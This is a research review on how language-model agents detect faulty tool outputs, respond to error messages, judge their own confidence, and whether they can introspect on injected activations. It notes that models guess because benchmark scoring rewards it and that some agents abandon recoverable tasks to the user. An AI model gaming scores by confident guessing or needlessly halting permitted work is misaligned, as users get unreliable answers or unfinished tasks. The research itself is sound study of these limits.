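Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two situations by deliberately breaking tools. Six models worked on 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Some runs had no added fault, for comparison. In most of the others, software introduced one fault that produced an error message. It made a tool time out, removed a tool, or rejected a call as though one of its inputs had been renamed. In other runs, the tool seemed to work but returned an altered value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model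 that wasn't told which runs contained faults judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Wrong value that looked normal | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Agents missed about 41% of the wrong values, and their detection rate was 32.5 percentage points lower than when they got an error message. They probably noticed even fewer than this suggests, because they also reported problems in about a quarter of the runs where the tool had worked. But some of the altered values may have been impossible to detect. A price that is 20% too high may look reasonable, for example, whereas a fuel reading above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong. The study did not test how many of the faults a careful person would catch.

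The comparison used one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of three model families. The reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds of model completed the task about equally often. Noticing was judged from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. Three pairs are also too few to establish what reasoning models do in general.

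Kraishan told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this had no measurable effect on their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that a short warning helped, but in their study the models only had to judge a single result. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may lose its effect when the agent is in the middle of a longer plan. The signal for unlikely tokens that researchers found in Llama is evidently not enough to make an agent stop and question a figure.

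### What an error message tells the agent to do

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. The researchers stopped each task at a chosen point, made one tool call fail, and varied the error message. The agents could only call the tools.

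When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing input or a number in the wrong format, the five models recovered in roughly 80% to 99% of runs. The wording of the error message hardly mattered. A bare "Operation failed." worked about as well as a correct instruction, because the agent could see its own call and find the mistake in it. Together with Kraishan's results, this suggests that agents recover well when an external signal reports a failure, and less well when they have to notice a mismatch themselves.

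An outside signal can also mislead an agent. In one set of tasks, the agent's login had expired, but it had a login tool and had used the right credentials earlier in the conversation. When the error message gave only the cause of the failure, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of runs. When the message also included an instruction to run a command in a terminal, which the agent didn't have, Astra recovered in 6%. In most of the failed runs, it left the repair to the user. Adding the same instruction lowered the older GPT-5.5's recovery rate by only 18 percentage points.

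Advice to wait caused similar trouble. When a service refused a call because it had received too many requests, the message "Wait before retrying." led to recovery in only 6% of runs on average. Naming the call to repeat raised this to 88%. Even "Operation failed." led to recovery in 59% of runs, apparently because agents that didn't know the reason just tried again, and in this test a second call always worked.

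Xu and Wu think that the newest models take written instructions more literally, and they point out that OpenAI and Anthropic describe their models in a similar way. They tested only 24 scenarios for each kind of failure and counted every run that ended without a repair as unsuccessful, although some users would rather have an agent stop and ask than look for a way round a refusal, especially when it lacks permission. Stopping is harder to defend when a login has expired, because the agent only had to repeat something it had already done in the same conversation. Astra could do this, since it usually logged in again when the message didn't mention a terminal.

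## Whether models know what they know

Reviewing answers would help more if a model could identify which ones need review. Psychologists call knowledge of one's own knowledge metacognition, and divide it into monitoring and control. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who judges how much she has learned (monitoring) and stops studying when she thinks it is enough (control). A language model monitors itself if it estimates how likely it is to be right. It exercises control if it acts on that estimate by declining to answer, checking with a tool, or asking the user for a missing detail.

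A model's estimate of whether it knows an answer and its use of that estimate can fail independently. The model may correctly estimate that it probably doesn't know and answer anyway, or it may answer because it wrongly estimates that it does know. In both cases, the user sees the same confident wrong answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of its answers that are right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Its confidence discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

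| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its seven right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence in its three wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For model B it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

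Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone who learns what its "90%" means can find every mistake. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix from outside than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a formula can lower a stated 90% but can't separate answers that all have the same confidence.

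### Ways of reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, but models use the scale crudely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which over 75% of stated confidences between 0 and 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. A stated number, like the words "I'm not sure", may also just imitate the training text.

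Researchers can instead read the probability that the network assigns to its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

Another way to tell whether a model is guessing is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement showed that the model was guessing, which no single reply did. This method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

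Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier or formula that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer will be right. A probe can detect information that does not appear in the model's output. But it must be trained on questions with known answers, so part of what it learns comes from those answers.

### Early evidence of self-knowledge

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' answer probabilities were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and the largest model picked that option too rarely. A model can evidently be good at comparing options and still be poor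 at judging whether any of them is true.

The researchers then had models answer questions freely, showed them their own answers, and asked whether each was true or false. Without examples, the probability the models gave to "true" usually stayed near 50%. With twenty worked examples, the probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones.

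In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the model could predict that it knew an answer before giving one. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the share that were right. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It also discriminated well on arithmetic, at 0.928, although it had trained only on trivia. Its calibration was worse on arithmetic, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) of 0.194, compared with 0.151 on trivia. On a story-completion test, the model gave low confidence to nearly everything and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

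A predictor of whether a model will answer correctly may learn only which questions are hard for anyone, and nothing about that model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but much of the predictor's success could still come from judging how hard the question is.

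### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. Pretraining makes some errors hard to avoid because many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how much the text has missed, and a model that imitates the text will still produce a date for people it has never read about. It could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then it would imitate the text poorly.

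Post-training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from "I don't know", so a model that never guesses when unsure will score lower than an equally knowledgeable model that always does. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

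They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects −0.6 and should abstain.

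This argument is about control. Under the usual scoring, even a model that knew its own limits perfectly would score best by guessing, so not saying "I don't know" is weak evidence that a model can't monitor itself. The argument doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real assistants comes from test scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under both scoring rules.

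Post-training can distort a model's confidence in its answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar change in their assistant models, but largely fixed it by dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. With two options, this turns 99% into 86%. Training seems to have exaggerated those models' confidence without destroying the information it carried about which answers were likely to be right.

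### What a trained probe learns

Training can improve a model's estimates of its own accuracy, but it isn't obvious what the model has learned when this works. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this question in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The five question sets were academic questions with 4 or 10 options, medical questions with 4, and arithmetic with 4 or 10. Some topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, appeared only in the final test.

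The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Before training, they asked each model to state how likely it was to be right. These estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then trained a LoRA add-on together with a probe on the model's final activations to predict accuracy. On the test topics, these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

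The improvement between those measurements can't be credited to training alone, because a probe also replaced the stated number. The add-on left the trained copy unable to answer questions, so strictly speaking the copy was predicting how the original model would do.

Yax and colleagues next compared the probe's output with the model's consistency, meaning how strongly its probabilities concentrate on one option. They define it as

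1 − *H*/log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities. Equal probabilities give a consistency of 0, and certainty about one option gives 1. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 nats and log 4 is 1.386, so its consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 = 0.88. If the favoured option had been right, the accuracy would have been 0.97, but the consistency would still have been 0.88.

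On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was often high when it reliably chose the same wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On four-option arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

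The likely reason is that the arithmetic test resembled the arithmetic training, whereas ophthalmology differs more from the other medical topics. The confidence of arithmetic-trained models also followed consistency on medical and academic questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. The correlation was moderate, at 0.49.

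Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A teacher who has marked a pupil's homework can predict, without access to the pupil's thoughts, that he will struggle with long division. In much the same way, a model trained on its own results can predict its accuracy on similar questions. Consistency is a property of the model's own processing, so it is available for any question. It also appeared earlier in training and remained when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where the ability to track accuracy largely disappeared.

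If this is right, a falsehood that a model holds as firmly as a truth may produce the same internal signal, and better calibration won't remove that limit on self-monitoring. People may have a similar limit, since a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian found that people's confidence in what they see reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy. But the models tested were small and had no chance to reason. A model that works out an answer in two different ways might expose a firmly held mistake that neither its confidence nor a probe would reveal.

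### How recent models compare with people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested 18 models and 36 people (12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students). On metacognition, the weakest human group scored 18.1% higher than the median model, although the best model scored slightly above the human groups overall. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the gap may not hold for models of late 2026.

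The metacognition score also combines three different tests. One subtracts the expected calibration error from 1, so a model can do well without any discrimination, as model A would. Another is a questionnaire in which models rate how well statements about metacognition describe them, so it measures self-description. The third asks which of the conditions given in a problem the model used to solve it. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on this test, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that progress elsewhere doesn't improve self-monitoring. But they scored it only on problems the model had solved, so stronger models may have been scored on harder problems with more conditions to report.

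The survey by Liu and colleagues, from July 2026, describes models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as generally weak to moderate. Larger models usually do better. Reasoning doesn't reliably help, and in one study of digit manipulation, long chains of thought made self-assessment worse even as they improved the answers. On some tasks, such as predicting American football results, commercial models did this better than people, though these comparisons often used fewer than 50 examples. People were better than models at lowering their confidence after seeing they had done badly.

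Comparing models by AUROC is difficult because the score partly depends on how well each model does the task. Some researchers therefore use the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it should, given the model's performance. A value of 1 means confidence uses all the information behind the answer. The survey gives M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence read from token probabilities. These figures come from different models and tests, but they suggest that some of the information in the network is lost when a model states its confidence as a number.

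### Predicting success on long tasks

Self-knowledge is more useful to an agent than to a model answering trivia, because an agent may spend hours on a task it can't finish. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, and reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

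The researchers also let models decide whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose a task earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success will accept the task, for an expected gain of 0.4 points. If its real chance is 40%, it will lose 0.2 points on average. This is a fault in monitoring, whereas Kalai and colleagues describe a fault in control. When the context included some of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others didn't.

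Predicting success is also hard because an agent's prospects change as it works. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that search for information over many steps. An agent with low confidence midway could still succeed by changing the direction of its search, and high confidence midway didn't guarantee success. Low confidence is therefore a poor reason to give up, though it may be a good reason to change direction.

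Training can improve these predictions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent that stated its confidence at every step of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The agent's reward depended on how well each number matched the eventual outcome under a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. Under the Brier score, one such rule, someone who believes the chance of success is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming 100%.

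Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, it could recognize which tasks it would probably fail. It was less able to distinguish successful from failing attempts at the same task, although some of this ability appeared in another text game. Most of the improvement therefore resembles what Yax and colleagues call third-person knowledge. An agent that knows a task is usually too hard can hand it to a person at the start, but it has to monitor its current attempt to notice when that attempt is going wrong.

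### Tests that need no words

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers test their self-monitoring by observing how they act when uncertain. A monkey might have to classify lines as long or short, with a third response that skips the trial without reward or punishment. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* explains that monkeys can learn to skip the trials they are most likely to get wrong, those near the boundary between long and short.

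*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes another version, in which skipping earns a small fixed payoff. If skipping earns one pellet, a right answer earns two and a wrong answer earns none, the animal should skip whenever its chance of success is below one half. The penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues would give language models the same kind of choice. Watson sensibly treats an animal's bias and its metacognition as separate traits, since an animal that skipped a third of the trials at random would show caution but no knowledge of its own limits.

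Even well-chosen skips may not come from self-monitoring. A monkey could simply learn that middling lines go badly and avoid them. To count as metacognition, the behaviour has to depend on a cue that arises inside the animal, a requirement discussed in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys can carry the skip response over to new tasks, which is hard to explain by a rule about lines. Disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex also impairs monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy, so the two seem to depend on partly separate processes.

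The same objection applies to language models, since the difficulty of a question is a public cue that any well-read observer could use. The accuracy signal in the experiment by Yax and colleagues is like the monkey's rule about middling lines in that it works only near the training examples. Consistency is a better candidate for a private cue because it carries over to unfamiliar topics. But the researchers read it out with a probe and didn't test whether the models use it when deciding how to answer. Christopher Ackerman came closer to testing this with games, modelled on the animal experiments, that required models to act on what they knew instead of reporting it. According to Liu and colleagues, the models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and use those predictions in the game.

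## Whether models can monitor their internal states

A model that monitors itself needs a cue that outsiders can't get from the question alone, but such a cue may not be enough. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection, defined as reporting one's own internal states by accessing them. The report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal (privileged access), and it must come from a second-order representation, which is an internal state about another internal state.

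A system can have privileged access to its internal states without a second-order representation of them. Suppose the activations in one layer of a model normally have an overall size between 90 and 110, and tampering raises it to about 130. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size exceeds 120 will catch nearly every case of tampering, and nobody could do as well by reading the model's input. But the program only compares a number with a threshold and prints a sentence. Nothing in it represents the activations as altered, and it would print the same sentence if an odd word in the input raised the size to 130. Reading activations is also too common in a network to count as introspection. A model that classifies a film review as favourable does it too, and as Singh and colleagues point out, nobody thinks that such a model is introspecting.

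Researchers have no direct test for second-order representations, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. But some findings would be evidence that a model has them. An internal signal that represents abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for instance to express doubt. When researchers separate the abnormality from its usual cue, such as unusually large activations, the signal should still track the abnormality.

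### Putting a concept into the activations

Asking a model what it is thinking about proves little, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by creating the internal state himself. He first released the work in October 2025 and tested the Claude models of that time.

He had a model read "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before its answer, and subtracted the average activations for the same sentence with other words in place of "bread". The result was a list of numbers that roughly stands for bread. In a new conversation, he multiplied this list by a chosen strength and added it to the activations of one layer. Real lists are far longer, but if the activations were (0.5, 1.0, −0.2) and the list for bread were (0.3, 0, 0.1), a strength of 2 would change the activations to (1.1,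 1.0, 0).

In the new conversation, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Another model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model might have inferred the thought from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheatres in passing, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

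Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Weak injections mostly went undetected, and very strong ones produced garbled text. Sometimes the model denied an injection while its answer showed the injection's effect. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

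Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. One was that an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, but the same injections didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. Another was that an injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and that claiming to detect it is just a way to do so. But the model still detected 18% of the injections when the instructions let it talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The results did depend heavily on how the set-up was explained. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave answers suggesting that it had detected the concept in just 2 of 50 cases.

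The experiment meets the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness also includes a second-order representation, which he says he doesn't show directly. He argues indirectly that an urge to say "bread" can produce the word "bread" but not the answer "yes", because answering "yes" takes a further step. However, the threshold program takes such a step too.

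### An odd prompt and no injection

In this design, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and made only the prompt unusual. Before the question, they told the model that it was obsessed with a topic such as sushi and must bring it into every conversation. They used five open models because people outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations.

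Four of the five models often mistook odd prompts for injections. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with an odd prompt, but in only 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in no ordinary trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms in ordinary trials, as Claude had, but they also mistook odd prompts for injections. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, reported an injection after 3.8% of the odd prompts and none of the real injections.

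These answers are partly reasonable, because the models could choose only between an injection and nothing. When the prompt says that a model is obsessed with sushi, there is some reason for it to answer that a thought about sushi was injected. The researchers therefore ran another version with a third option, manipulation of the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

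| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported interference in 78% of the trials with an injection and 34% of the untouched trials. In the injected trials, it reported an injection about as often as a manipulated prompt. It reported a manipulated prompt more often after an injection than after an actual manipulation of the prompt. It still distinguished the two to some extent, since it reported an injection in 40% of the injected trials but only 17% of the trials with a manipulated prompt. With another wording, its answers were near chance.

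The comparison with Claude is also imperfect because Llama did best when the injection came in layer 2, almost at the input, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the model. An injection as early as layer 2 may affect later layers much as an odd word in the input would. Singh and colleagues tried later layers too, but Llama was no more accurate there.

A model's failure to name the source doesn't rule out self-monitoring. A person can notice that a tune is running through her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop. Singh and colleagues accept this and add that a model could pass their test without a second-order representation. Their result mainly weakens the claim that the models' reports specifically track interference with their activations. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain most of the same answers.

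### What switches off the "no"

If we can't distinguish between these explanations by observing behaviour, we might be able to by examining the network's internal workings. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, searched Gemma-3-27B for the parts that produce the reports. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. The team injected 500 concepts at a middle layer, and the model detected about 39% of the injections with no false alarms.

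The researchers traced the reports to two groups of features. "Gate" features push the model towards answering "No". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond weakly to injections in some direction, and together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model reported one in up to 25.1% of cases.

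Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the model. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time when they also reset the gates. Macar and colleagues connect this with a replication by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in which models often detected that something was wrong but named the wrong concept.

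The ability to detect injections seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about as often without one as with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, while training on good answers alone didn't produce it. Pairs from any subject helped to some extent, so it isn't clear what the model learns from them.

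Post-training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a fixed vector to add to the activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without false alarms. Opus 4.1's 20% may therefore understate what such models can detect.

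The circuit is more sophisticated than a general push towards "yes". For some pairs of concepts, injecting either the difference between them or its exact opposite led to detection, which no single "yes" direction could explain. But the circuit still looks much like the threshold program, because weak signals add up until they switch off a default answer. The experiments don't show that the gates represent anything like "my processing is abnormal", or that Gemma uses them to become more careful. Recording the gates while the model reads a gaslight prompt would be informative. If their activity dropped then too, they would be detecting oddness in general.

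### Predicting one's own answers

Models don't encounter injections in ordinary use. A more natural test is whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same responses. The models predicting their own responses were more accurate.

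Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but they point to a simpler explanation that Binder's group had also raised. A model can predict the second letter of its answer by working out the answer internally and reading off the letter. Similarly, a person can tell whether she says "sofa" or "couch" by seeing which word comes to her. Neither the model nor the person needs to represent their own mental states to do this. Siyuan Song and colleagues doubt that models have privileged access at all. According to Lindsey, they found that models predict other models better the more similar the two are, and that models predict themselves no better than this similarity would lead one to expect.

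In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented characters, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled of the positive results. Each character chose among things of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, and gave random weights to five attributes. The training data included thousands of choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices followed. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights. Further training in accurate self-report raised the correlation to 0.74 on kinds of choice that the training hadn't covered.

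The weights weren't in the text of the conversation, so this result is good evidence of privileged access. It is weaker evidence of monitoring, because the model may have learned a fact about its choices during training, along with the habit of making them. Similarly, a traveller can know from memory that she prefers window seats without observing herself choose one.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) claim in *Me, Myself, and π* that leading models have privileged access without any special training. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In one, a model predicts a particular word of the answer it will give. In another, it predicts what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. It must make both predictions without writing out any reasoning first. In a third task, it identifies which of five phrasings of a question led to one of its answers. In the last,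 it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model must guess the word from them. On average, models did better with themselves than other models did with them. If there were no real difference, one that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

This comparison doesn't distinguish introspection from similarity between models. Two copies of a model share their associations, so one will understand the other's clues even if neither can examine its own states. A fairer baseline would be another model that closely resembles the one being predicted, since an average over different models includes some that behave quite unlike it. A model can also work out the start of its answer internally, even when it is forbidden to write out its reasoning.

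On dilemmas, GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would choose after reasoning came closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choice did. But asking for a prediction could have produced this result merely by making the model less confident, without giving it any knowledge of its later choices. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily. If reasoning leads a model to option A 60% of the time, an immediate answer that favours A with 99% probability gets a penalty of 1.18 nats, while an even split gets only 0.02.

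### Labels made from activations

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues tried to test access to activations more directly. They gave a model short descriptions of actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. They reduced the model's activations for each description to a single number and labelled each number high or low. The model then read a series of descriptions with their labels and had to predict the labels of new ones. It did considerably better than chance, and the researchers concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

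But a model can predict labels derived from its activations without monitoring those activations. If the number mostly reflects whether an action is wrong, the model can learn that pattern from the labeled examples. Singh and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on only the numbers that represent each input word before the network's layers process it. For labels based on the direction in which the activations varied most, the classifiers did at least as well as the models.

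They also made meaningless labels by shuffling the ethical judgements before deriving a direction from them. Accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The original results therefore don't establish privileged access. The failure on shuffled labels is also mild evidence against privileged access, because a model that could read any direction in its activations should have learned these labels too. The model might still have access to meaningful directions.

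A 2026 experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues has the same weakness. The prompt contradicted something a model knew, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured the true answer and the false one, sorted each measurement into one of three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the input numbers for pairs like "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time for the true answer and 55% for the false one.

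### Returning to the topic

A model might also monitor itself without being asked for a report. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, prompted Llama-3.3-70B to explain ordinary subjects while steering its activations at every token towards an unrelated topic. In one trial, they prompted it to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics.

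The model restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 trials, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better. Four smaller models recovered this way in less than 1% of trials. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart.

The model may have restarted its answer because it detected the steering or because it read the odd text it had written. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text it received, compared with 2% to 3% in matching runs with steering. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with half of those under steering. The text alone is therefore enough to explain the restarts, so they are not evidence that the model has privileged access to its internal states.

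After the correction, the answer stays largely on topic even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. The model may stay on topic because the recent text is about the right subject. The researchers examined 447 recoveries and scored the relevance of what the model wrote under steering.

| Text before the part that was scored | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
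| The model's own text up to and including its correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from something inside the model that resists the steering, but an explicit admission of a mistake may also keep a model on topic better than ordinary text does. The comparison probably also favours the natural recoveries, because the researchers selected cases in which the model recovered, whereas the other continuations could turn out badly.

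Some evidence suggests that internal processes contribute to the restarts. Switching off 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers cut the share of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off comparable random features didn't reduce recoveries. But the 26 features may only be responding to the text, so although the sustained recovery could involve privileged access, the experiments don't establish that it does. They also provide no evidence of a second-order representation.

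### What a model can put into words

A network may be able to report only part of what it computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compare this part to the global workspace. In one theory of the brain, this workspace makes a small set of contents available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how their brains adjust their posture.

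The researchers identify reportable contents with the Jacobian lens. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures how activations affect a model's later output, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that could readily appear in that output. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places these representations in a band of intermediate layers. The commentary grew out of discussions with Lindsey during the research, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

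A workspace of this kind would help explain how an internal state can affect a report at all, which privileged access requires. But a representation of bread is still about bread even when the model can readily name it, whereas a second-order representation would be about that representation, with a content like "I am thinking of bread". A workspace might also hold second-order representations, but it could make thousands of concepts reportable without them.

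### Reasons made up afterwards

People also give confident reports about processes they can't observe. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a made-up explanation without intending to deceive. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Asher Koriat, who found that people sometimes judge how well they have memorized something by how familiar it feels.

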